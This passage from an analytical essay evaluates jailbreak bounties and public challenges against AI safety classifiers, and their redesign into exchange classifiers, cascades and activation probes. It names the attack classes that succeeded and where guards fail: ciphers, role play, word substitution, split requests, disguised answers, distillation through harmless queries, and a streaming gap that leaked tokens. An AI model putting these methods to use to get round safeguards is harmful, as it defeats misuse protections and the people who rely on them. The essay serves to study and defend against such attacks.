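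This suggests that the scores overstate how much dangerous help the participants got. Some of the nine reports with seven or more answers would probably look much less impressive if an expert graded them. Scores can also be too low, because a rubric may omit useful information that the helpful-only model did not mention. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error. For their later automated test, they added a final step that the bounty's grading lacked, in which a model checked whether the answer addressed the original question.

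The weak grading also makes the hours harder to interpret. Participants wanted to be paid, and rewording a question until its answer passed was apparently easier than getting the classifiers to allow an openly harmful one, so some of the 4,720 hours went into beating the grader. Sharma and colleagues point out that none of the successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks, which work on models without classifiers while keeping the request openly harmful. This is a good sign for the classifiers, but we don't know what the same people would have found if they had been paid only for usable answers.

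### An error outside the classifiers

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The researchers found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content, but the surrounding software had not stopped the answer immediately, so participants could receive up to 128 more tokens, or very roughly 100 words.

Sharma and colleagues blamed the deployment rather than the classifiers, and they did not count the report as a universal jailbreak. That is fair in a study of how well classifiers recognise harmful content, but an attacker would still have received the text. Scoring every token is useful only if the system acts on the score immediately. Running the classifier on saved conversations would not have revealed this error. The researchers concluded that testers should attack the whole deployed system as well as the classifiers.

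### What each safeguard contributed

After the programme, Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of the participants' queries on models with different safeguards. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate | Reduction from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | About 16% | – |
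| Refusal training | About 14% | About one eighth |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | About six sevenths |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | Three quarters |

The input classifier made the largest difference, but it also came first, so the output classifier could add only what the input classifier had missed. The comparison doesn't include a model with only an output classifier, which might have stopped most of the same attacks. The figures show that the two classifiers together are much better than one, but not which to keep if a developer can use only one.

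Refusal training looks almost useless in this table, and even so the table overstates its protection, because many of these reworded prompts failed even on the helpful-only model. In the later automated test, which left out such prompts, 86% of attacks got past refusal training alone.

A success rate of 0.5% also allows many individual successes, because one query in 200 succeeds and a persistent participant could send far more than 200. This is how dozens of reports could contain an answer to the easiest question while none contained answers to all ten.

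### How much came from refusing so often

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues had deliberately put robustness first when they designed the classifiers and set the cutoffs. Anthropic says the prototype was also expensive to run.

The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 14% to 0.5%, so they were clearly recognising attacks. Blocking 44% of requests at random, the same share the classifiers refused, would have cut it only to about 8%, and an attacker could simply ask again. But a guard that refuses this much can treat anything slightly suspicious as an attack, including reworded questions that a usable guard would have to allow. A company would have to make the guard refuse far less before releasing it, which would open many more gaps than the participants had to work with.

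The improved version with the same rules refused only about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer of the sampled attacks worked on it than on the prototype. This is encouraging, but the participants had written those attacks for the prototype and had no chance to study the new version and adapt. The retrained model in *Rainbow Teaming* likewise looked much safer when tested with old attacks than with a new search. Sharma and colleagues warn that the results for the improved version may not be fully representative.

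Later tests on more usable guards went worse for the defenders. Participants in a public demo in February 2025 found a universal jailbreak within a week. Cunningham and colleagues then used a similar bounty to test an input and output classifier calibrated to refuse 0.1% of WildChat requests. Participants found four jailbreaks that got all eight questions answered at half detail. They reported that this took an average of 27 hours, about as long as the average active participant spent on the prototype.

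The programmes used different questions, rules and classifiers, and later participants could learn from earlier attacks, so the lower refusal rate may not be the only reason the results differed. Still, I don't expect the prototype's result to carry over to a guard people can use, and the later results support this.

### From ten questions to a fifty-step process

Sharma and colleagues used their toy model of an attacker who needs help with a series of steps to connect the bounty to real harm. They assumed the attacker had a 95% chance of completing a step after an answer as detailed as a helpful-only model's, 50% after an answer with half the detail, and 5% otherwise.

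For the guarded model, they started from their best participant, who had answered six of the ten questions in full detail. They assumed that an attacker gets a fully detailed answer at 60% of steps and a half-detailed answer at the other 40%. The average chance of completing a step is then:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The chance of completing each step is 0.95 with an unguarded model and 0.77 with a guarded one. Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the whole process is about 7.7% (0.95⁵⁰) without the guard and about 0.0002% (0.77⁵⁰) with it, a reduction of about 36,000-fold.

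Sharma and colleagues report a larger figure, a median reduction of 10⁵ (100,000-fold), which is best read as an order of magnitude. In the median case, an attacker gets full detail at exactly 30 of the 50 steps. At those 30 steps, the attacker is as likely to succeed as one facing no safeguards. At each of the other 20, the chance of success is 50% instead of 95%. The reduction is therefore (0.95 ÷ 0.50)²⁰, or about 376,000-fold.

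The two figures differ by a factor of ten because each additional fully answered step nearly doubles an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who gets 40 fully answered steps instead of 30 is about 600 times as likely to finish, so a few lucky attackers raise the mean far above the median. Much of the mean comes from the roughly 3% of attackers who get around 37 or more. The median describes a typical attacker, but a developer worried about the total number of successful attacks should use the mean, and so the smaller reduction.

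Both figures depend heavily on the assumption that an attacker gets one try at each step. The table below shows the results if the attacker can repeat a failed step, assuming that each try is independent and the other numbers stay the same.

| Tries allowed per step | Success without the guard | Success with the guard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | About 36,000-fold |
| 2 | 88% | 0.5% | About 190-fold |
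| 3 | 99% | 7.7% | About 13-fold |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 53% | About 2-fold |

With five tries per step, the guard only halves the attacker's chance of success. This estimate is too pessimistic for many real processes, because an attacker who is missing a crucial detail may fail the same way every time, and each try takes time and materials. But it shows that the reduction of several orders of magnitude comes largely from forbidding retries.

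Assuming that steps are independent can make the predicted chance of success too low or too high. A jailbreak that works on one question may well work on similar ones, which would make long runs of success more common than the model predicts. Some questions may also resist every attempt, as the hardest question in the bounty nearly did, and one such question could stop the whole process if it were an essential step.

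The 60% figure is uncertain too. Sharma and colleagues consider it generous to attackers, since it comes from the best participant, who had feedback from an imperfect grader. However, the bounty did not reward full detail, which a real attacker would want. The assumption about the remaining steps matters even more. If the attacker got nothing useful at those steps, the average chance per step would fall to 0.59 and the reduction would rise to about 20 billion. The model is useful for seeing what matters, but a developer can't use it to judge whether a guard is good enough, because debatable assumptions can move the result between 2 and 20 billion.

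*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the results of large exercises like this one are hard to connect to real-world decisions. It proposes measuring effort instead. Red teamers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled after a given amount of time, including time lost to account bans.

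The developer then combines these curves with expert estimates of how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of work and how much time novices are willing to spend. This gives an estimate of the risk with the guarded model, and the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without any model. The approach can account for retries because each one adds to the attacker's time.

The expert estimates are still guesses, and Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer, not a test they ran. But a bounty could measure what their method requires, which is how long each participant took to get each answer. Sharma and colleagues instead estimated the total hours for the whole programme. The method would also require attackers who keep going for long enough. Clymer and colleagues count only novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, while the average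 active participant in the bounty spent about 26 hours.

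## Public challenges and later bounties

Anthropic chose the participants in its 2024 bounty, and the guard they attacked could not be sold because it refused too many harmless requests. From 3 to 10 February 2025, the company ran a public demo in which anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose classifiers blocked help with chemical weapons.

The demo had eight levels, each with one forbidden question. Another copy of Claude compared each answer with an answer from an internal model without safeguards, and the participant passed the level if the two shared enough detail.

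### Five quiet days and four successes

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. The same number of people passed the first question, so the count apparently leaves out anyone who tried it and failed. The totals for chats and hours may also be slightly low, because The Decoder (2025) quoted Jan Leike of Anthropic giving the same totals on 9 February, a day before the demo closed.

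Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on days six and seven. One of them, a team of two, used what Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak. Another used a borderline universal method that needed substantial changes for some questions, and for the last one the participant had to supply parts of the answer. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions with methods that did not count as universal. Two more people passed the seventh level but failed the eighth.

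On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different participants won the two prizes. Anthropic then decided to also pay the other two participants who passed every level, bringing the total to $55,000.

Anthropic gave no benign refusal rate for the demo system. On the day the demo opened, the company announced an increase of 0.38 percentage points for an updated version of the classifiers, but did not say in the announcement whether the demo ran that version. It may well have, since both covered chemical weapons. Without a rate for the demo itself, we can't say how much a system that held out for five days would inconvenience ordinary users.

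The rules differed from those of the earlier bounty in several ways that probably affected the result.

| | Invited bounty, 2024 | Public demo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | Open to anyone, 339 counted |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours over two months | About 3,700 hours over seven days |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
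| Feedback | Which answers passed, with one resubmission for most of the programme | An automated grader that participants could rerun |
| Money | Up to $15,000 per report, depending on the answers obtained | Two prizes, each for the first to succeed |
| Benign refusal rate | About 44% | Not published |
| One method for every question | Nobody | One clear case and one borderline |

Anthropic says that the quick feedback from its grader made the demo easier than a real attack.

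### What got through, and what changed

The most successful strategies were ciphers and encodings that got past the output classifier, role play (often set up in the system prompt), harmless words in place of suspicious ones, and prompt injection. Participants wrote all the text themselves, so even the prompt injections were user jailbreaks rather than attacks through third-party text.

These are all familiar classes of attack. Sharma and colleagues had trained their classifiers on disguised examples and told the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. The demo therefore seems to have failed mostly in rows of the grid where the developer already had training data. Anthropic did not publish the winning prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether participants found new variants, new combinations, or old attacks that the classifiers should have caught.

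Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, so that participants could attack a fixed target. It says that in production it could watch for users who are repeatedly flagged, investigate them, and update the classifiers. The average participant sent almost 900 chats, which would be easy to notice if many of them were blocked. The demo therefore tested the classifiers without the monitoring and updates that Sharma and colleagues had recommended using alongside them.

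The grader also refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic fixed this and regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped at the last level. The fix would have changed 0.26% of gradings across the whole demo, and most of the people affected had run the grader again.

Anthropic said it would use the results in later versions of the classifiers. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the redesigned system of Cunningham and colleagues, no attack produced answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's.

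### How to read a bounty that finds nothing

Suppose a working attack takes 30 hours to find on average and is equally likely to be found in any hour. The chance of finding nothing in t hours is then about e^(−t/30). A ten-hour search would find nothing about 72% of the time, so a test that short would usually make this guard look unbroken.

How much the silence should reassure a developer depends on how weak or strong the guard might be. Suppose the developer thinks the guard is equally likely to be weak, with an average of 30 hours, or strong, with an average of 3,000 hours.

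| Hours of search with no success | Chance of this if the guard is weak | Chance that the guard is weak, given the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 72% | 42% |
| 30 | 37% | 27% |
| 60 | 14% | 12% |
| 90 | 5% | 5% |

Ten hours without a successful attack barely change the odds, but 90 hours nearly rule out the weak guard. By the same formula, after T hours without a success, a developer can be 95% confident that the average time to find an attack is more than about T/3.

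By this rule, the invited bounty's 4,720 hours without a ten-question jailbreak would imply an average of more than roughly 1,600 hours to find one. The demo produced one clear universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, which is consistent with that bound. If jailbreaks of the prototype had occurred at the demo's rate, the chance of seeing none in 4,720 hours would still have been about 28%, or about 8% if the borderline case counts. The difference between none and one is therefore only weak evidence that the prototype was harder to jailbreak, even before accounting for the different questions and rules.

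The rule depends on discovery being equally likely in each hour, and in the demo it clearly wasn't. If each of the four successes had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, all four would have fallen on the last two days only about 0.7% of the time. Participants presumably learned as they went, and passing eight levels takes a while. The prizes announced on the third day may also have attracted better attackers. If Anthropic had closed the demo after five days, it could have truthfully reported that nobody had passed every level, even though the guard would have been no stronger.

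Total hours can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose everyone needs 20 hours to learn how a guard behaves and then finds an attack after another 30 hours on average. If 300 people spend ten hours each, none of them finds an attack, but if 60 people spend the same 3,000 hours at 50 hours each, about 38 of them do. A report on a bounty should include how the hours were distributed across people, and ideally how long the most persistent ones worked. Participants averaged about 26 hours in the invited bounty and 11 in the demo.

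A bounty can also end without a winner because its goal was too demanding. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic's first bounty required a single universal jailbreak, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. The requirement is less arbitrary than he suggests, because someone following a long technical process needs many reliable answers. But his objection does apply to how results are reported, since "no universal jailbreak" could mean that the best attack worked on one question or nine. Anthropic published a chart of how many people passed each level of the demo, which is much more informative than the number who finished.

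### OpenAI's private bounties

OpenAI has run a series of bounties on biological misuse. The first, described in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), tested ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. Applicants submitted a track record and a 150-word plan, and OpenAI also invited testers it trusted. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biological and chemical questions from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts.

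For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the ten questions and added a rule that the prompt must not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and restricted the test to Codex Desktop, the company's coding application. It also dropped the fixed prize for using several prompts, though OpenAI could still make smaller awards for partial wins. In July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026).

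| Model | Questions | Top reward | Added condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Ten | $25,000 | – |
| GPT-5 | Ten | $25,000 | No moderation triggered |
| GPT-5.5 | Five | $25,000, later $50,000 | No moderation triggered, Codex Desktop only |
| GPT-5.6 | Not announced | $50,000 | Not announced |

The changes make the rounds hard to compare. Five questions are easier to answer than ten of the same difficulty, but OpenAI has not said whether the difficulty stayed the same. The moderation rule makes the task harder, and the coding application might too.

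Under that rule, an attack that obtains every answer and then sets off an alarm counts as a failure and earns nothing. This is reasonable if moderation steps in before the answers arrive, but if it acts only afterwards, the attacker may lose the account and still keep the answers.

OpenAI does not seem to have published results for any of these bounties. Participants can't publish results either, because they all sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers prompts, answers, findings and communications. In its system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to learn whether a reproducible universal jailbreak existed and, if so, to fix it quickly. The card reported no findings, but the bounty had only just opened. The safeguards chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published more than two months after the GPT-5.5 round opened,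 has no section on the bounty either.

So outsiders don't know whether anyone has won, how many people took part, how long they searched, or how close the best of them came. Any of these details would help them judge the guard. For example, the lack of a winner is fairly good evidence that a guard is strong if 200 people were active, but almost no evidence if only six people took part and they gave up after an afternoon.

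In April OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and in July it raised the reward for the same model to $50,000. This is weak evidence that nobody had claimed the original prize, since raising the reward would be odd if someone had. But the July terms don't limit the reward to the first winner, and OpenAI may have wanted more applicants.

OpenAI discloses much more about its automated search. It reports spending over 700,000 GPU-hours looking for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, it solved 10%, which fell to 0% after further fixes. The 0% applies only to the attack those fixes targeted. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks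 probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make them slow and difficult to find.

### A public bounty that leaves jailbreaks out

OpenAI (2026) invited the public that March to report safety problems that don't qualify as ordinary security flaws, in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*. The program covers agents that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account controls. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI refers people interested in them to its private campaigns.

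The programme does cover third-party prompt injection, which Google DeepMind studied in Gemini. In these attacks the user is the victim, not the attacker. The user's agent reads text planted by someone else, then leaks the user's data or does something else harmful. A guard that looks for dangerous chemistry wouldn't help, because the planted instruction might only be to forward an email. Reports about injections therefore reveal very little about how well a model refuses harmful requests from its own user.

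OpenAI rewards a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. This spares the company from sorting through flukes, but it excludes less reliable attacks that could still do a lot of damage. If an injection works 10% of the time and 1,000 agents read the page it is on, it hijacks about 100 of them.

OpenAI does accept some reports relevant to jailbreaks, namely those about evading suspensions and bans or bypassing controls on automation. Bans slow down a jailbreaker only if opening another account is difficult, so a flaw in these protections would weaken the defense against jailbreaks even if no one had found a new jailbreak.

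OpenAI doesn't explain why it excludes jailbreaks, but a likely reason is that they are easy to produce and hard to fix one at a time. The programme makes exceptions for flaws with a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps", and most jailbreaks have no such steps. It specifically rules out tricks that make the model rude or get it to repeat what a search engine would find. An open offer to pay for every jailbreak would bring in thousands of such tricks.

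The exclusion is defensible, but under it the public programme could run for years without a jailbreak report and provide no evidence about coverage. A low number of rewarded reports is therefore not evidence that the model refuses well.

### Contests as a source of attacks

Gray Swan, founded in 2023 by Carnegie Mellon professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, runs contests continuously instead of one at a time. According to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in a regional edition of Forbes, about 15,000 people use its Arena to attack models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The contests' goals vary widely, and one challenge asked participants to make models reveal medical records or reproduce the complete lyrics of a well-known song.

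The article follows Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, who entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. He started because he enjoyed watching the models fail, and came to think that the testing was important. The prize is not the main reason people like him take part.

The contests supply training data for two products. Shade is an automated attacker that keeps searching a customer's system for weaknesses, and Cygnal is a guard that reads prompts and outputs and blocks harmful answers or forbidden tool use. Together, the contests and products form a commercial version of what the rest of this field does in experiments, where people find attacks, a program uses them to look for more, and a guard is trained on the results.

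Gray Swan's public challenges should help with the main weakness of automated red teaming, that a generator mostly produces attacks it has already learned. Thousands of people with different habits will try things that a model doesn't. But the range of their attacks still depends on the challenges Gray Swan sets. A contest about hijacking agents produces examples of third-party injection, and a guard trained on those may be little better at catching a user who asks for something dangerous in a cipher. Success rates from agent-hijacking contests shouldn't be averaged with those from contests where the user makes the harmful request, because the attacker, the victim and the forbidden result all differ.

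Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells defenses to some of the companies whose models it tests. This gives it good reason to find attacks, but less reason to publish how often its own guard misses them.

### Who searches and what they report

A prize for the first success attracts people who think they can win quickly. It also discourages everyone else once someone wins, so the number of winners is a poor measure of how many attacks exist. In the demo, the third and fourth people to finish could not have known that Anthropic would pay them. The invited bounty instead paid by the number of questions answered. This gives people a reason to report partial attacks, although participants also learned to exploit the grader.

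Larger prizes help only if skilled people believe they have a reasonable chance of winning. Suppose someone expects to spend 50 hours on a $25,000 bounty and thinks the chance of winning is 5%. The expected payment is $1,250, or $25 an hour. Doubling the reward raises this to $50 an hour, which still may not attract a professional who could earn more elsewhere with certainty.

Information about the system can matter more than money. OpenAI reports that AISI used its knowledge of the system's design to build attacks on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in 2025, talking with the company's engineers roughly weekly and sometimes testing specially made configurations. While attacking GPT-5.6, AISI and four private firms could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' labels. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round, often within hours. The bounty terms mention no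 such access. If people without it find nothing, an attack may still be easy to find for someone who can see which part of a prompt triggers the classifier.

Real attackers don't have this access either, so tests that provide it overstate how quickly an outsider would succeed. But a failure to find attacks is much stronger evidence that none exist when the testers have this access, so a developer who wants to know whether an attack exists at all should prefer informed testers.

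Account bans, by contrast, can make a deployed product harder to attack than a contest system. OpenAI says it may restrict, suspend or ban accounts that show repeated signs of misuse, so an ordinary attacker has to spend time on new accounts or send fewer, more careful prompts. A contest without bans lets people learn from hundreds of failed attempts, which helps them find weaknesses but makes the contest a poor way to estimate how long an attack on the deployed product would take.

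Disclosure rules affect both who takes part and what the public learns. An academic who needs to publish has little use for a bounty under a non-disclosure agreement, and somebody who finds an attack may prefer to keep it or sell it. In the earlier example of a guard that takes 30 hours on average to break, ten hours of search has a 28% chance of finding an attack. If half the people who find one don't report it, the chance that the developer receives no report rises from 72% to 86%.

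Developers have good reasons to keep successful attacks on biological safeguards secret, at least until they have fixed them, but they can keep the prompts secret and still publish other details. Anthropic published the classes of attack that beat its demo, the hours spent and the number of people at each level, none of which would help anyone build a weapon. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Red Teaming Challenge for New Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a contest with a $500,000 prize fund, in which participants submitted up to five problems, each with a reproducible report, and a write-up of how they had found them. The contest's subjects included deception and sabotage rather than weapons, so openness carried less risk. For the biology bounties, OpenAI could publish the number of active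 participants, their hours and the best partial score without revealing any prompts.

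## Redesigning the classifiers after gaps were found: Constitutional Classifiers++

A bounty is most useful to a developer for the attacks it uncovers, which show what to fix next. Cunningham and colleagues, who presented their redesign at the ICLR 2026 conference, first attacked the older design, in which one classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer. They found that attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. They then built three successors and paid people to attack each one.

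### Why more examples could not close the gaps

Anthropic usually responds to a new jailbreak technique by applying it to the classifier's training examples and retraining. This works only if the classifier's input contains enough information to distinguish an attack from an innocent conversation. An output classifier scores only the answer. If the answer replaces revealing words with innocent ones, the same text could follow a harmful prompt or a harmless one, and the classifier has to give it the same score in both cases.

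Suppose one such answer appears 1,000 times, 990 times after a harmless prompt and 10 times after a harmful one. The output classifier sees only the answer, so it must block all 1,000 or none. More training examples would only bring its estimate of the probability of harm closer to 1%. A classifier that also reads the prompt could block the 10 harmful cases and allow the other 990.

This limit applies only to disguises that depend on the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues point out that many disguised answers, such as those in a standard encoding, can be understood without the prompt, and more training examples could help with those.

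Split requests are harder to classify for a different reason. The prompt contains all the pieces, but an input classifier would have to find them in a long, harmless text and join them. The guarded model often joins them itself when it starts to answer, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers that input classifiers learn to block, but by then the input classifier has already run. The output classifier still checks the answer, but the attacker can have the model disguise that as well.

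Sharma and colleagues gave the input classifier a rule against coded communication. The rule covers some of these attacks, but the classifier still has to predict from the prompt what hidden content the answer will contain.

### Reading the prompt and answer together

The first successor replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt before the model answers, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model generates it, using the prompt as context. The system stores its computation on the prompt so that the classifier does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

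Cunningham and colleagues found that their ordinary input classifier already worked well as an exchange classifier, so they used it for both jobs with no special training for the second. It seems that the classifier had learned from its training data to recognise many of these attacks, but in the old design it did not receive the model's answer as input.

Constitutional Classifiers++ compared the designs by paying people to find one attack that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack was counted as a high-risk vulnerability if the model answered at least six of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The older design had 0.019 of these per thousand attempts and the exchange classifier had 0.009. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average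 of 27 hours' work each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did, and its finder reported spending 100 hours on it.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of reading the prompt and answer together. In the older system, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 3.5 read the prompts and a smaller model read the answers. In the new one, the Haiku classifier reads both, which is why it uses about 50% more compute. Larger classifiers caught more attacks in the experiments of Sharma and colleagues, so part of the improvement may come from using a better classifier on the answers. The comparison doesn't include a Haiku-sized output classifier, which would have been a useful control.

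An exchange classifier also evaluates only one conversation at a time. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, describes a study in which researchers asked a guarded model only harmless questions and trained an open model on the answers. On a set of chemical weapons tasks, this training closed about 39% of the gap between the open model and a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With answers from Claude 4 Opus, it closed as much as 71%. No exchange in such an attack needs to contain anything forbidden, so a classifier that classifies every exchange correctly would still not stop the attack.

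### Sending only suspicious conversations to the better classifier

Running a Haiku-sized classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, and nearly all exchanges are harmless. The second successor was therefore a cascade. A small classifier scores every exchange, and a larger one, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, scores only those the small one flags.

The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If running the large classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs:

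1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier contributes 0.33 to this total, or 77% of it, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. So total compute depends mostly on how much the first stage uses. Passing 5% of traffic to the second stage instead of 10% would save only about another 12%.

In the older design, either classifier could block a conversation by itself, so a harmless conversation had two chances of being wrongly refused. In the cascade, the system blocks a conversation only if both stages flag it. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there only adds some computation. But an attack that the small first-stage classifier misses never reaches the large one. If the small classifier flags 99% of attacks and the large one catches 95% of those, the cascade stops about 94%, and improving the large classifier can't raise that above 99%. The researchers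 therefore set the first cutoff low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from a newer model and a more efficient pipeline, which made the updated large classifier use three times less compute even without the two-stage design. Attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as before, 0.009 per thousand attempts, but they found them faster than on the exchange classifier, after an average of 33 hours.

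OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 also have two stages, but the first stage screens for a topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's first stage screens for jailbreak attempts. A topic filter is simpler to train, but it sends all biology questions, including students' homework, to the second stage, which uses more compute.

### Classifying the guarded model's own activations

The last successor made the first stage nearly free. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score:

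zₜ = v · aₜ + b

Here aₜ contains the concatenated activations from all layers at token t, and v and b are learned. The sigmoid σ turns the score into a probability of harm.

The guarded model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds only the multiplication. In an illustration with open models, Cunningham and colleagues put this at about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

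The probe may also help with Wei and colleagues' worry about filters weaker than the main model, because it reads the main model's activations after much of the decoding has taken place.

Two changes to the training made a large difference. The first, smoothing, averages the probe's score over the last 16 tokens so that one odd token cannot stop an answer. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores +10, the average is −1.25, still on the harmless side of zero. In use, the system replaces this with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because that requires storing only one number. Windows longer than 16 tokens made the results worse, presumably because they also average away short stretches of real harm.

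The second change is to the loss. An ordinary loss would punish the probe for giving a low score to the innocent opening of a harmful answer. The researchers instead weight each token by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

In this formula, z̄ₜ is the smoothed score. As in the older output classifier's loss, y is the label and BCE is the penalty. The weights add up to 1, and τ, which was 1 in these experiments, controls how strongly they favour the highest scores.

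For example, the probe might score the first 80 tokens of a 100-token harmful answer at −4 and the last 20 at +3, which is sensible if the harm begins at token 81. With equal weights, the average penalty would be about 3.2, almost all of it from the first 80 tokens, and training would push their scores up. With the new weights, those tokens get only 0.4% of the total weight and the penalty is about 0.06, so training barely changes the scores.

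If the same scores came from a harmless answer, nearly all the weight would fall on the 20 tokens that the probe wrongly rated as harmful, and the penalty would be about 3. Developers also want this, since a false alarm anywhere in an answer stops the rest of it. The new loss worked better than the one Sharma and colleagues used for their output classifier, a loss that gradually switched to the highest score so far.

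Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not used in training. When the probe used activations from all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with the Haiku 4.5 classifier. Using fewer layers gave worse results. According to the reading of the published chart in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, attack success roughly tripled without either the smoothing or the weighting.

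The 1.4% figure is probably too low, because the test counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after the harmful part of the answer had been sent. In the automated test of the older guard, about 1.2% of all attempts produced answers that were already harmful when the system stopped them. A similar share here would nearly double the 1.4%.

Adding more synthetic data did not improve the probe once it had trained on about a quarter of the training set. A probe has few adjustable weights compared with a language model, so it probably stops benefiting from more data sooner. To improve it further, a developer has to improve its inputs or how it is trained.

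### Why a probe and a classifier work better together

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The combination also did better than two external classifiers (separate language models that read the text) used together, even though that pair takes more compute to run.

Averaging two scores helps less when they tend to be wrong on the same conversations. If two equally noisy scores have errors with correlation ρ, their average has (1 + ρ)/2 of the error variance of either score alone. With a correlation of 0.9, as might happen with two similar classifiers trained on the same data, 95% of the variance remains and the second classifier adds almost nothing. With a correlation of 0.5, 75% remains.

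Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked attacks less similarly than the two external classifiers did. A bad detector would also rank attacks differently, so this alone does not prove that their errors overlap less. But the probe was about as accurate as the Haiku classifier, and the combination beat both, so reduced overlap is a convincing explanation. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to report results, which slightly inflates the results for all the combinations. Equal weights did almost as well, so the effect is probably small.

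Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence on where probes and language models fail. It compares a probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same model instructed to act as a classifier, using both to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks.

| Attack prompts | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
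|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 26% | 14% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 42% | 21% |

The probe did better on two of the four kinds of attack, and the language model on the other two. In the cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to the language model. This gave a lower overall error than either alone, although the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. Google has since deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini.

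Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. That may be true of attackers who can only send prompts, but there is little evidence for it. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and the probe's 42% miss rate on stories came from prompts that another Gemini model wrote in a single attempt. An earlier study of ten attack methods also found that probes did badly on any method left out of their training.

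A simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in prompts of up to a million tokens, because a few harmful tokens barely change the average over so many. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by taking the highest score over short windows. But a similar method with a plain linear probe flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security.

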